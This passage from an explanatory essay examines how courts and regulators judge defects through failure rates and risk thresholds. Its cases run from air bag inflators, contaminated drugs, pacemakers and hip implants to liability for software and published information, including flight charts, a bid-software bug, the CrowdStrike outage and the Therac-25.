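Under *Wheels*, the performance of comparable parts is relevant, and NHTSA found that other manufacturers' inflators had produced only one comparable rupture in the United States. It started with 18 confirmed ruptures of those manufacturers' front air bag inflators, not counting Takata's, which were defective and led to the recall of about 67 million air bags. It then removed ten ruptures that happened abroad, six that involved substandard or imitation products, and one in which the inflator had apparently been damaged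 with a tool.

Each exclusion is defensible. A product already under recall for exploding is a poor benchmark, and the agency also left out four foreign ruptures of ARC's inflators. But the result depends heavily on which companies count as peers. The agency also compared counts, seven against one, rather than rates, because it did not estimate how many of the other companies' inflators had deployed. The one peer rupture killed someone, and the carmaker recalled every model with that type of inflator, so nobody knows how many more would have burst.

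Further evidence came from ARC's own factories, where in August 2017 the company began using an automated borescope, a small camera, to check inside each finished inflator for debris. By March 2023 ARC had rejected 195,166 inflators, and NHTSA knew of no rupture in any that had passed the inspection. Since the welding process had not changed, the agency inferred that many older inflators also contained debris. This evidence is persuasive but limited, because the agency did not say how many inflators had been examined, so the rejection rate cannot be calculated, and most debris evidently does no harm.

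Early in the investigation, manufacturers collected 918 used inflators from scrapyards and set them off. Seven had debris intruding on the exit hole, yet all 918 worked normally. Some companies cited this as evidence that there was no defect, but it is very weak evidence. At a rate of one rupture in 193,000 deployments, the chance of seeing even one in 918 is about half of one percent, so the test would almost certainly have produced no ruptures even if the inflators were as dangerous as NHTSA believed.

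### Was the risk worth a recall?

The companies' other main argument was that future ruptures would probably be too rare to make the risk unreasonable. At the agency's rate, another million deployments would cause about five ruptures. NHTSA accepted that ruptures would remain rare, but it relied on the carburettor decision and added that a driver can neither detect a bad inflator nor do anything about it once the air bag deploys. A rupture can also kill the person the air bag is meant to protect.

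The agency argued that the cost balancing in *Wheels* concerned parts that wear out, which inflators do not. This reading favours the agency and is rather narrow, since Leventhal used worn tyres and brakes as examples while explaining what "unreasonable" means throughout the Act. The agency had better support in the carburettor case, where the court had refused to extend the allowance for wear to a part that drivers do not expect to replace.

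The difference matters because a recall of this size would probably fail a cost-benefit test. Suppose that without a recall there would be seven more ruptures, as many as in the whole period up to 2023, and that each did $10 million of harm, as if every one were fatal. The recall would prevent $70 million of harm, or about $1.40 for each of the 51 million inflators. That is less than the cost of a mechanic's time, let alone a new part. With ten times as many ruptures, the figure would still be only $14.

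The same arithmetic makes inspection easier to justify at the factory, where a camera can check each inflator during production. As with the Pentium, the manufacturer could have prevented the fault much more cheaply than anyone could remove it afterwards.

In December 2024, NHTSA resumed its investigation instead of following its second decision with a recall order, so the courts did not have to decide whether one rupture in 193,000 deployments is too many.

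### The DTN60DB inflators

The agency acted more decisively against another inflator, marked DTN60DB, which it banned in 2026. These inflators are Chinese-made replacements for the original ones in drivers' air bags. They can explode in a crash and send large pieces of metal into the driver's chest, face or neck. By early September they had killed 11 people and severely injured three, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026). The first ten deaths were in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas, and the eleventh, in Dallas on 27 August, was in a Chevrolet Equinox. The agency believes all the victims would have survived their crashes if the inflators had worked properly.

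The DTN60DB's fourteen casualties are only twice ARC's seven ruptures, but its failure rate must be far higher. Nobody has published a reliable count of DTN60DB deployments, so the rate is unknown. If each casualty came from a separate rupture, the inflators would have had to deploy about 2.7 million times to match ARC's rupture rate. A replacement part found in a few models is very unlikely to have deployed that often, since 2.7 million is twice the estimated number of deployments for all of ARC's 51 million inflators over more than two decades.

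The DTN60DB failures were also deadlier. Eleven of the 14 known victims died, compared with one of the eight people whom ARC's inflators killed or injured in the United States. Minor injuries may have gone unreported, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The two products also had different origins. ARC's inflators were original equipment from an established supplier, and more than a dozen carmakers would have had to replace them in tens of millions of vehicles. The companies had good reason to contest the agency's figures, and they had the engineers and records to do so. By contrast, *The U.S. Government Still Has No Idea Who's Making Deadly Aftermarket Airbags* (Chemello, 2026) reported that, as of July 2026, the government had not confirmed who made the DTN60DB inflators. The suspected manufacturer was a company in China's Jilin province.

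That made the inflators easier to condemn but harder to remove. An ordinary recall relies on a manufacturer that can trace its products, write to the owners and pay for repairs. Owners usually check for recalls by entering their vehicle identification number on a website, but that number describes the car as it left the factory. News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026) warns that a search may therefore miss the replacement inflators, so the owner of a used car can find no recall listed even with one of them in the steering wheel.

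## Drugs and implants: contamination limits and measured failure rates

A drug can work as intended and still kill some of the people who take it. Clozapine, a treatment for schizophrenia, causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells in about one patient in a hundred. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, would almost certainly not have accepted that risk in a headache tablet, but it approved clozapine in 1989 for patients whom other drugs had not helped, provided they had regular blood tests.

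The FDA approves a drug if studies show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will use it. The tolerable rate of harm therefore depends on how severe the disease is and what other treatments exist.

### Why a dangerous drug need not be defective

American liability law reaches a similar result through comment k, an official note to section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability. It covers products that nobody can make safe with present knowledge. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often did serious damage. Doctors were still right to use the vaccine because rabies is almost always fatal. Under comment k, such a product, "properly prepared, and accompanied by proper directions and warning, is not defective".

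Courts disagree about how far this protection goes. In 1988 the California Supreme Court extended it to the design of every prescription drug, partly because it feared that strict liability would discourage research and raise prices. Many other courts decide drug by drug whether the risk was unavoidable and whether the benefit justified it. The Third Restatement is closer to California's position. It treats a prescription drug's design as defective only if no reasonable doctor who knew the risks and benefits would prescribe it to any class of patients. Even thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects around 1960, would pass that test today, because doctors prescribe it for a blood cancer and a complication of leprosy.

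Because a drug's design is so hard to challenge, lawsuits over side effects usually focus on the warning. The manufacturer generally has to warn the doctor, who then advises the patient. FDA approval of the wording does not always protect the company. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician had lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA-approved label mentioned the danger, but a jury found the warning too weak, and the United States Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The case depended on whether the label should have told doctors more plainly to avoid that method of injection, not on how often the drug caused gangrene.

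An AI company could make an argument based on comment k, since nobody knows how to build a general-purpose chatbot that never fabricates. But the argument works only for errors that nobody can avoid without losing the product's benefit. It would be weak for a legal research tool that invents court decisions if the company could have checked each citation against a database of real ones.

### Recalls the FDA can order and recalls it can only request

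The FDA sorts recalls into three classes according to the danger to health:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause any harm, but still breaks the rules, for example through a minor labelling fault.

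None of the classes has a numerical threshold. The definitions combine likelihood and severity, so a drug that often causes a temporary rash and a drug that very rarely causes cancer can both be in Class II.

For most drugs, the FDA can only request a recall, even in Class I. A 2018 law lets it order recalls of controlled substances such as opioids. It can also order recalls of medical devices, and of biological products such as vaccines when a batch presents an imminent or substantial hazard. If a company refuses a request, the agency can still warn the public and ask a court to seize the drug or stop its sale.

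### 96 nanograms a day

Comment k protects only drugs that the manufacturer has properly prepared, and regulators do set numerical limits on contamination. In the summer of 2018 regulators learned that valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a chemical that causes cancer in animals and probably in people. The contamination came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient for many brands. Some years earlier it had changed its manufacturing process, and the new combination of chemicals could produce NDMA as a by-product.

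The FDA set the acceptable intake at 96 nanograms, or billionths of a gram, a day. The method comes from M7, a guideline on cancer-causing impurities that drug regulators and manufacturers drew up through the International Council for Harmonisation. It starts with experiments on rats, which suggest that a daily dose of 0.0959 milligrams of NDMA per kilogram of body weight would give tumours to half the animals over a lifetime. It then assumes that risk falls in proportion to the dose, all the way down to zero. To get from a risk of one in two to the target of one in 100,000, the dose has to be 50,000 times smaller. The last step converts the result to a person who weighs 50 kilograms:

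0.0959 mg per kg ÷ 50,000 × 50 kg = 0.0000959 mg, or about 96 nanograms a day

The model predicts one extra cancer among 100,000 people who take this amount every day for 70 years. Roughly 40,000 of them would develop cancer anyway, so no study of patients could confirm the prediction. The model makes the cautious assumption that risk falls in a straight line from high doses in rats to tiny doses in people, and the target of one in 100,000 is a policy choice. A target of one in a million would have given a limit of 9.6 nanograms.

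The limit applies to daily intake, so the permitted concentration depends on how much of the drug a patient takes. At valsartan's highest daily dose, 320 milligrams, it is 0.3 parts per million. The worst tablets the FDA tested contained about 20 micrograms of NDMA, about 210 times the daily limit. The agency estimated that if 8,000 people had taken the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, one of them might develop cancer as a result. Scaling up the risk at the limit gives almost the same answer. Taking 210 times the limit for 4 years instead of 70 gives 210 × 4/70, or 12 extra cancers per 100,000 people, about one in 8,300.

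Companies began recalling valsartan in July 2018. Once a batch was over the limit, nobody had to show that it had hurt anyone or that a competitor's tablets were cleaner. In 2019 the FDA found a related impurity, NMBA, in losartan, another blood pressure drug, and gave it the same limit of 96 nanograms. But enforcing that limit at once would have caused a shortage, so the agency temporarily let some companies sell losartan with up to about ten times as much. This was reasonable under the agency's own model, which implies that six months at ten times the limit adds a cancer risk of about one in 1.4 million. Suddenly stopping a blood pressure drug can be dangerous within days or weeks.

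In September 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy that tests the drugs it sells, reported more than three million nanograms of NDMA in a single tablet of ranitidine, the heartburn drug best known as Zantac. Its equipment had heated the samples, and the heat turned ranitidine into NDMA. The FDA used a cooler method and found far less, but some products still exceeded the limit of 96 nanograms a day, and the agency asked their manufacturers to recall them. Further tests showed that NDMA built up in the tablets during storage, especially in warm conditions. A tablet that met the limit at the factory might later exceed it in a bathroom cabinet, so in April 2020 the FDA asked companies to withdraw every ranitidine product from the American market.

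### Why the limit did not win the lawsuits

Tens of thousands of people with cancer sued the companies that had sold ranitidine. In December 2022 Judge Robin Rosenberg, who was handling the federal cases in Florida, found the methods of the claimants' experts unreliable and excluded their testimony on whether ranitidine can cause any of five cancers, including stomach and liver cancer. Those cases could not continue without the experts. A Delaware judge let similar experts testify in more than 70,000 state cases, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 2025, holding that the judge had applied too lenient a standard. By then GSK, which developed Zantac (brand-name ranitidine), had agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 cases without admitting liability. The settlement is poor evidence that the drug caused cancer, because it reflects the cost and risk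 of fighting so many claims.

Exceeding the limit did not prove causation. The regulator sets a limit to keep a small, uncertain risk away from millions of people, while a claimant has to show that the drug probably caused one particular person's cancer. Courts often take that to mean that the drug at least doubled the risk. On the FDA's figures, the worst valsartan tablets fall far short of that. They would add 12 cancers per 100,000 people to about 40,000 ordinary ones, so the chance that NDMA caused any one patient's cancer is about 0.03 percent.

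Anton Pottegård and colleagues, in the *BMJ* in 2018, followed about 5,000 Danish valsartan users and found no clear increase in cancer. But the typical follow-up was under five years, and cancer can take decades to appear. In 2021 Willy Gomm and colleagues compared about 780,000 German patients. Those who had received potentially contaminated valsartan had no more cancer overall than the rest, but 16 percent more liver cancer. Even if NDMA caused that whole increase, it would account for only about one in seven of the liver cancers in that group.

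### Boston Scientific: when membership of a group is enough

In July 2005 the American manufacturer Guidant warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could slowly degrade and let in moisture. The moisture might drain the battery early or stop the device from pacing the heart, without warning. The FDA published Guidant's count of 69 possible failures among about 78,000 devices, or roughly one in 1,130. The Australian regulator, the TGA, reported that 52 of the 69 were confirmed, four devices were still under analysis, and 13 had never come back for testing.

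The figure of one in 1,130 understated the danger to patients who still had the device. Nobody had reported a failure in the first 44 months of use, and the risk rose after that. The 78,000 pacemakers used to calculate the figure included those that were replaced, or whose owners died, before the seal had time to degrade. In its *Urgent Medical Device Safety Information & Corrective Action* (2005), Guidant estimated that about 28,000 were still in use and predicted that between 0.17 and 0.51 percent of them would fail during their remaining life. That is 48 to 143 failures, or between one device in 590 and one in 200. Guidant added that the true rate might be higher, because doctors do not report every failure.

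Guidant advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers and offered new ones for free. Two German patients had theirs replaced that autumn, and the old devices were destroyed before anyone examined them. Their health insurer, AOK, sued for €2,655 for one patient and €5,914 for the other. AOK could show that both pacemakers belonged to a suspect group, but not that either had a bad seal. On Guidant's figures, each would probably never have failed. An expert told the German courts that pacemakers in this group were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as usual, according to the Bundesgerichtshof (2015), Germany's highest civil court.

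That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether this was enough. Under the 1985 European directive, which a new directive replaces for products marketed from 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The German judges suggested that, because a faulty device can kill, patients should be able to expect a failure rate close to zero.

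The CJEU's *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015) reached a similar result without adopting that figure. The court reasoned that the safety people may expect from a product depends on its purpose and on who uses it. A pacemaker keeps a vulnerable patient alive, so the required level of safety is particularly high. Such a product lacks that safety if it has an abnormal potential to injure someone, and every device in the group shares that potential. A court may therefore treat the whole group as defective without proof that a given device is faulty. The CJEU thought this fitted the directive's aim of dividing the risks of modern technology fairly between manufacturers and injured people.

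The ruling makes liability work rather like a recall. The pacemakers had not failed, and the insurer claimed the operation to replace them as the injury. The CJEU read "personal injury" broadly enough to include the operation, and held that compensation covers whatever is necessary to restore the level of safety that patients may expect.

The same judgment covered implanted defibrillators, which deliver a shock when the heart beats dangerously fast. A magnetic switch in some of Guidant's defibrillators could stick and stop them from responding. Guidant had recommended only that doctors disable the switch, and according to the German judges, doing so put patients in no danger. The CJEU left the German courts to decide whether disabling the switch would have been enough. If so, the manufacturer would not have to pay for a replacement operation.

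AOK's two claims for pacemaker replacement averaged about €4,300. At that price and Guidant's predicted failure rates, preventing one failure would cost roughly €840,000 to €2.5 million. Not every failure would have killed the patient, and replacement surgery has its own dangers. Still, a manufacturer could defend this expense far more easily than the cost of recalling ARC's air bag inflators.

Lonardo criticised the court for never specifying what "abnormal" means. A risk 17 to 20 times the usual one is plainly abnormal, but the judgment does not help decide whether the same is true of a product that fails two or three times as often as its rivals. Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, objected that the claimants were health insurers, not patients, and that the court did not consider whether insurers should bear some of the risks they exist to cover.

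### Gee v DePuy: hips that wore out early

Three years later an English court decided a case in which the parties disputed the abnormal risk itself. An artificial hip is a ball that turns in a lined cup. From 2002 the manufacturer DePuy sold a system called Pinnacle in Britain, with plastic, ceramic or metal linings. Surgeons hoped that a metal ball in a metal lining would outlast the usual metal ball in plastic, especially in younger and more active patients. But metal surfaces shed tiny particles as they rub, and in some patients the immune system reacts to them and damages the tissue around the joint. A surgeon may then have to replace part or all of the hip, an operation called revision.

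312 patients sued over 341 metal hips. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018), nearly all manufacturers had sold similar products and faced similar claims, which the courts put on hold until this trial was over. The British statute followed the European directive, so the court again had to decide what level of safety people were entitled to expect when the product entered the market.

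In *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018), the claimants first argued that the tendency of metal-on-metal hips to shed harmful metal was itself the defect. Mrs Justice Andrews, in the High Court, rejected this for much the same reason that underlies comment k. Penicillin and aspirin can kill a patient who is allergic to them, yet they are not defective. All artificial hips shed particles and wear out if the patient lives long enough. If a known risk of normal use counted as a defect, every metal-on-metal hip would be defective, however rarely it did harm.

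The claimants' second argument was that these hips failed abnormally often. Andrews accepted that this could be a defect in law. On Andrews's reading, the defect in *Boston Scientific* was likewise the greatly increased risk of failure, not the possibility that a pacemaker might stop. The claimants therefore had to prove that the metal hip had a materially higher risk of early failure than a suitable alternative.

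### Ten years, and compared with what?

"Early" meant within ten years of the operation. DePuy objected that the claimants had picked that period because their data went no further, and that a metal hip might do worse than a plastic one over ten years but better over twenty. The judge saw some merit in this but accepted the period, because in 2002 surgeons generally told patients to expect a hip to last at least ten years. The National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service, had also used ten years in its 2000 benchmark for the best hips, under which no more than 10 percent should need revision in that time.

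The claimants' main evidence came from the National Joint Registry, which has recorded hip operations in England and Wales since 2003. Its 2017 report estimated that 13.98 percent of the metal Pinnacle hips would need revision within ten years, compared with 4.18 percent of metal-on-plastic hips that, like the Pinnacle, were fixed without cement.

Only 540 of the metal hips had been under observation for the full ten years. The registry estimated the risk of revision with the Kaplan-Meier method, a standard statistical technique that calculates the risk on each day after surgery among the patients still under observation, then combines the daily risks into a total. A patient who dies or drops out after three years still contributes three years of evidence, but the later part of the estimate is based on fewer people.

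Nearly everything then depended on the comparator, the product against which the metal hip would be judged. The claimants wanted to use Pinnacle hips with other linings, since these had the same cup and differed only in the lining material. This comparison was statistically attractive, but Andrews rejected it because the other linings were new products too, and nobody in 2002 knew how well they would perform. On the claimants' approach, a new hip could count as defective even if it was safer than everything already on sale, because the same company had launched a better one alongside it. That might give a company a reason to keep a very good product off the market.

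Andrews chose the type of hip that younger patients would most likely have received before 2002, a metal ball in ordinary plastic, fixed without cement. The British registry had no clean figure for this type, because its plastic hips included a tougher plastic that came into wider use during the 2000s, and many had gone to older and less active people. Andrews preferred the Swedish hip registry, which surgeons had also relied on in 2002. The table compares the estimate for the metal Pinnacle with the figure for each candidate.

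| Comparator: uncemented hips | Revised within ten years | Metal Pinnacle's 13.98 percent as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| British registry, 2017 report | 4.18% | 3.3 |
| Swedish registry, 2000 report (operations 1988–1998) | 14.2% | 1.0 |
| Swedish registry, 2002 report (operations 1992–2002) | 16.7% | 0.8 |
| Swedish registry, 2014 report (operations 1994–2004) | 8.3% | 1.7 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the figures from the 2000 and 2002 reports cover only patients with osteoarthritis whose implants had worked loose. Those figures leave out some revisions, so if anything they understate how often the older hips failed. Even so, the metal hip looks more than three times as bad as its predecessors or no worse, depending on which row it is compared with.

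Andrews concluded that in 2002 surgeons expected about 15 percent of such hips to fail within ten years, and that the public was not entitled to expect a new hip to do much better. It did not matter if the older hips later turned out to be more reliable than anyone had believed, or that NICE tightened its benchmark to 5 percent in 2014. Under the same rule, a court would judge a new AI legal research tool by what people knew of its rivals when it went on sale, even if much more accurate ones appeared a year later.

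This reasoning protects manufacturers from hindsight, but it is somewhat hard on patients. Specialists knew the 15 percent figure, while patients were told that a hip should last 10 to 15 years and that some fail sooner, but not how many. The first recipients of the metal hip were also told that it would last longer than the older type. Ian Haley, who received one in 2007, remembered his surgeon promising 20 years, but he needed revision after five.

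### Why the claimants lost

Andrews also doubted the 13.98 percent figure. In April 2010 the British medicines regulator told doctors to monitor patients with metal hips, and alarming news reports followed. The estimated share of metal Pinnacle hips revised within five years was 2.85 percent in data from before that date and 5.25 percent in data from after it. Other types of hip showed no such jump. Doctors found some real damage sooner because they were monitoring patients more closely. But worried patients also reported more pain, and surgeons operated on metal hips when they would have left a plastic one alone. Publicity had similarly distorted the complaints about GM's X-cars.

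The trial examined six claimants in detail, and the Judiciary of England and Wales reports that four of them had not suffered an adverse reaction to metal. The six were not a random sample, since each side had picked three, but their cases showed that the registry's records of why surgeons had operated could be wrong.

It is harder to say how much these distortions mattered. If 4.18 percent was the right comparison, they would have to account for about 70 percent of the recorded revisions to explain the whole gap. The claimants' statistician, Alison Smith, thought it implausible that even 42 percent had lacked a proper clinical reason. But if the ten-year figure was inflated as much as the five-year figure seemed to be, the true rate was about 7.6 percent. That estimate is crude because surgeons before 2010 probably missed some genuine reactions. Andrews thought the true rate could well be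 10 percent or lower.

DePuy never offered a figure of its own. It had planned to call two statistical experts but dropped them after the claimants' experts had testified, and argued only that the registry's number was unreliable. That was enough, because the claimants had the burden of proof. The High Court found too many distortions of unknown size to conclude that the metal hip was probably much worse than its predecessors, whichever comparator the court used.

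The claimants had also avoided saying how much worse a hip must be before the difference matters. DePuy suggested at least twice the usual rate, which is roughly where the Australian hip registry starts to investigate. Andrews declined to set a threshold but gave examples. A new drug that was 5 percentage points more likely to kill or seriously injure patients than an existing one might well be defective. A hip with a revision rate of 5 percent might not be, even if a competing hip's rate was 2.5 percent. A court could more easily call a type of hip defective if half failed within ten years, compared with 10 percent of other hips.

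Comparing failure rates can also mislead when the patients differ. Uncemented hip implants in Sweden failed about three times as often as cemented ones, but surgeons had chosen them for younger patients, who wear out any implant faster. A rule that counted any implant failing at three times the usual rate as defective would have covered all the uncemented ones.

Andrews accepted that surgeons would probably not have chosen the metal Pinnacle in 2002 had they known the revision figures that later emerged. But she treated that as a question of performance, and the legal test covers only safety. The two are hard to separate for an implant, because a hip that performs badly leads to another major operation.

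Guidant's pacemakers were defective with a predicted failure rate of at most 0.51 percent, while a hip implant with an estimated rate 27 times as high was not. Pacemakers rarely fail and patients may die when they do, whereas everyone expects hip implants to wear out eventually. It also mattered that Guidant had identified a fault and measured its effect, so the insurer did not have to argue over the statistics. German law has not settled whether the pacemaker rule could ever apply to hips. The law firm FGvW reports that the Bundesgerichtshof avoided the question in a later case about a ceramic hip lining, because the lining had already broken and so the fault was not merely suspected.

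## Why software and published information escaped strict liability

Nobody in the pacemaker and hip cases doubted that the implants were products. Claims over software and published information often fail before a court considers how often the program or text is wrong. A judge may hold that information is not a product, that a licence limits the damages, that the loss was purely financial, or that someone other than the defendant wrote the words. These barriers developed separately, so a claim that gets past one may still fail at another.

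### Mushrooms and flight charts

In 1988 two people went picking wild mushrooms and relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe. After eating what they picked, both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, alleging that the book was misleading about how to recognise the deadliest species. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all their claims.

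The court reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. It feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful they had been. The readers proposed limiting strict liability to instruction books for dangerous activities, but the court replied that no clear line separates those books from others, because ideas of all kinds lead to action.

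The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. Putnam also did not have to print a warning, since it could not have known what to warn about without checking the book, which the law did not require. But a publisher can take on such a duty voluntarily. An earlier California court, for example, had let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval.

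The readers' best argument was that courts had already treated one kind of published information, the aviation chart, as a product. Jeppesen makes charts that pilots use to land when they cannot see the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes each landing procedure as a table of headings, distances and minimum altitudes, and Jeppesen turns the table into a picture. According to LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*, the company's chart for Martinsburg, West Virginia, showed a full instrument landing system, but the airport had no beam to guide a plane's descent. The federal appeals court in New York held in 1983 that a company that mass-produces charts must pay for accidents caused by defects in the charts.

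Another chart, for Adirondack Airport in New York, showed a 1,991-foot hill but left out a neighbouring one of 2,257 feet. On a snowy night in December 1972, a company jet flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the lower hill, hit the higher one. The jury blamed the crew, who had gone below the legal minimum altitude. The California Court of Appeal overturned the verdict in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985) because the jury should also have considered whether the chart was defective. It rejected the trial judge's view that strict liability covered only things that are dangerous in themselves, such as explosives, and said that a sheet of paper can be deadly if pilots steer by it. Jeppesen's own manual instructed staff to show the highest points, and adding the hill would have cost almost nothing.

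A chart could even be defective without containing a wrong figure. After a 1964 crash near Las Vegas, Jeppesen was accused of drawing a chart's overhead and side views to scales that differed by a factor of five. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a plane following Jeppesen's chart for Cold Bay, Alaska, had hit a mountain, killing all six crew. Jeppesen had accurately copied a government procedure, and the alleged fault lay in the procedure itself. The Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict of $11.63 million, reasoning that a manufacturer is liable for a defective component even if someone else made it.

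Six years later the same court explained why mushroom guides were different. It said a chart was a technical tool, like a compass, while a mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be treated like the compass.

This distinction is weaker than it looks. The foragers wanted to know whether a particular mushroom was poisonous, much as a pilot wants to know the height of a particular hill. Mass production doesn't distinguish charts from books either, since publishers mass-produce both. Putnam seems less blameworthy because it neither wrote nor edited its book, but strict liability does not depend on blame. Jeppesen had to pay even though the mistake was the government's.

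The risk to free speech is a better reason for treating charts and books differently. Jeppesen produced 8,000 to 9,000 charts of one kind, full of facts that its staff could check. A general publisher sells books on every subject, many of them containing opinions or disputed advice, and might respond to strict liability by dropping the riskier ones. But this is a reason to protect publishers in general, and a false statement about a deadly mushroom is still a factual error, like an error in a chart. The Third Restatement's comments resolve this inconsistency by approving of the protection for books and suggesting that courts should have handled false charts under the law of misrepresentation instead of product liability.

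### What counts as a product

Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products if they are distributed and used similarly enough to tangible goods, but services do not.

Software is hard to classify under this definition. A program sold on a disc in a shop is much like other goods, while one written for a single customer is closer to a service. The comments suggest that courts might look to sales law, under which many judges have treated mass-market software as goods. Treating software as goods has not always helped buyers, because the sales code also lets sellers limit their liability.

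The American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) reports a decision that applied section 19 to software. June Rodgers had sued over the murder of her son, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released a few days earlier. The court had used a program that estimates the risk of freeing a defendant before trial. The appeals judges held that the program was not a product because nobody distributed it commercially and because it supplied information and recommendations. The decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but the reasoning about information could apply to almost anything a chatbot writes.

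### A known bug and a $1.95 million mistake

In December 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson used a Timberline program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program displayed the same error message 19 times that day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the contract, and then found that its bid was about $1.95 million too low. According to ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, Mortenson's lawyer said the program sometimes failed to choose the lowest subcontractor's bid and sometimes added incorrectly.

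Timberline had known of a bug in the program. According to an internal memo written almost seven weeks before Mortenson ordered its copies, the bug appeared only when four conditions coincided and so did not seem to be a major problem. Intel had reasoned in a similar way about the Pentium, but the Hand formula multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose that correcting the bug would have cost $200 per customer and that a failure typically caused a loss as large as Mortenson's. The correction would then have been worth making if the chance of a failure exceeded about one in 9,750 per customer.

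No court had to do this calculation, because Timberline's licence limited damages to the fee the customer had paid. The licence was printed on the disc pouches and inside the manuals, but Mortenson said its staff had never seen it because the dealer had opened the packages and installed the program. In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), a majority of the Supreme Court of Washington held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program, whether or not anyone had read them. It also held that Timberline's knowledge of the bug did not make the limit unfair enough to strike down. The majority thought such limits especially acceptable in a purely commercial deal for an innovative product such as software, and noted that Mortenson was a national contractor that had used Timberline's licensed programs for years.

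Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the two sides had made their contract when the dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it. His view is closer to how most people would understand a purchase, although several other courts had supported the majority's approach.

The ruling would help a company much less if its software had injured someone. A licence generally does not bind bystanders, who have not agreed to it. Under the sales code that the court applied, a limit on damages is presumed unfair if consumer goods cause a physical injury. Section 18 of the Third Restatement likewise bars the seller of a new product from using a disclaimer to defeat a valid injury claim.

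### Losses of money alone

Mortenson would have struggled to avoid the licence by suing in tort, because it had lost only money and the economic loss rule generally bars such claims. In the leading American case on the rule, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies chartering supertankers claimed more than $8 million for repairs and lost income after the ships' turbines broke down. The United States Supreme Court rejected the claim because the only physical damage was to the turbines themselves. It reasoned that commercial buyers can protect themselves by negotiating a warranty, and that allowing such claims would let tort law displace contract law.

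The economic loss rule excludes most software failures from strict liability, because they typically delay payments, corrupt files or stop people from working. FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software* describes several computer cases that depended on whether the loss was "economic". If it was, the buyer had only the remedies in the contract. Classifying a loss is not always easy, and courts reached different conclusions about whether insurance for damage to tangible property covered computer losses.

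In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) puts the losses at about $10 billion, many of them suffered by people and businesses that did not use CrowdStrike's software. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued for at least $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. The judge allowed the trespass claim because Delta said it had switched off automatic updates. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that any award would be in the single-digit millions.

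The economic loss rule is harder to defend when the victims had no chance to negotiate. From 1999, British post offices used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 branch operators in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office chose the system and negotiated the contract, so the operators could not have asked Fujitsu for a warranty. English law has a similar rule against compensating purely financial loss, with narrow exceptions. Wilde argues in *Horizons of Pure Economic Loss* that this rule is unfit for the problems software creates.

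### Content that someone else wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. In 1995 an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received death threats and complained that the company was slow to remove the messages. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online from liability even though Zeran had alerted it about the messages.

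Section 230's protection resembles Putnam's in the mushroom case, but it comes from a statute and is broader. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so a company cannot use Section 230 to avoid liability for what it writes itself.

### Software inside machines

The barriers matter much less when software controls a machine that injures someone, because the machine is plainly a product, the harm is physical, and the software's output, such as a throttle command, is not an idea.

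The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated cancer with either X-rays or an electron beam. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the treatment beam at a metal target. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had already treated more than 500 people with the machine when, in March 1986, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program had not registered it, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The patient probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, a unit of radiation dose, instead of the intended 180.

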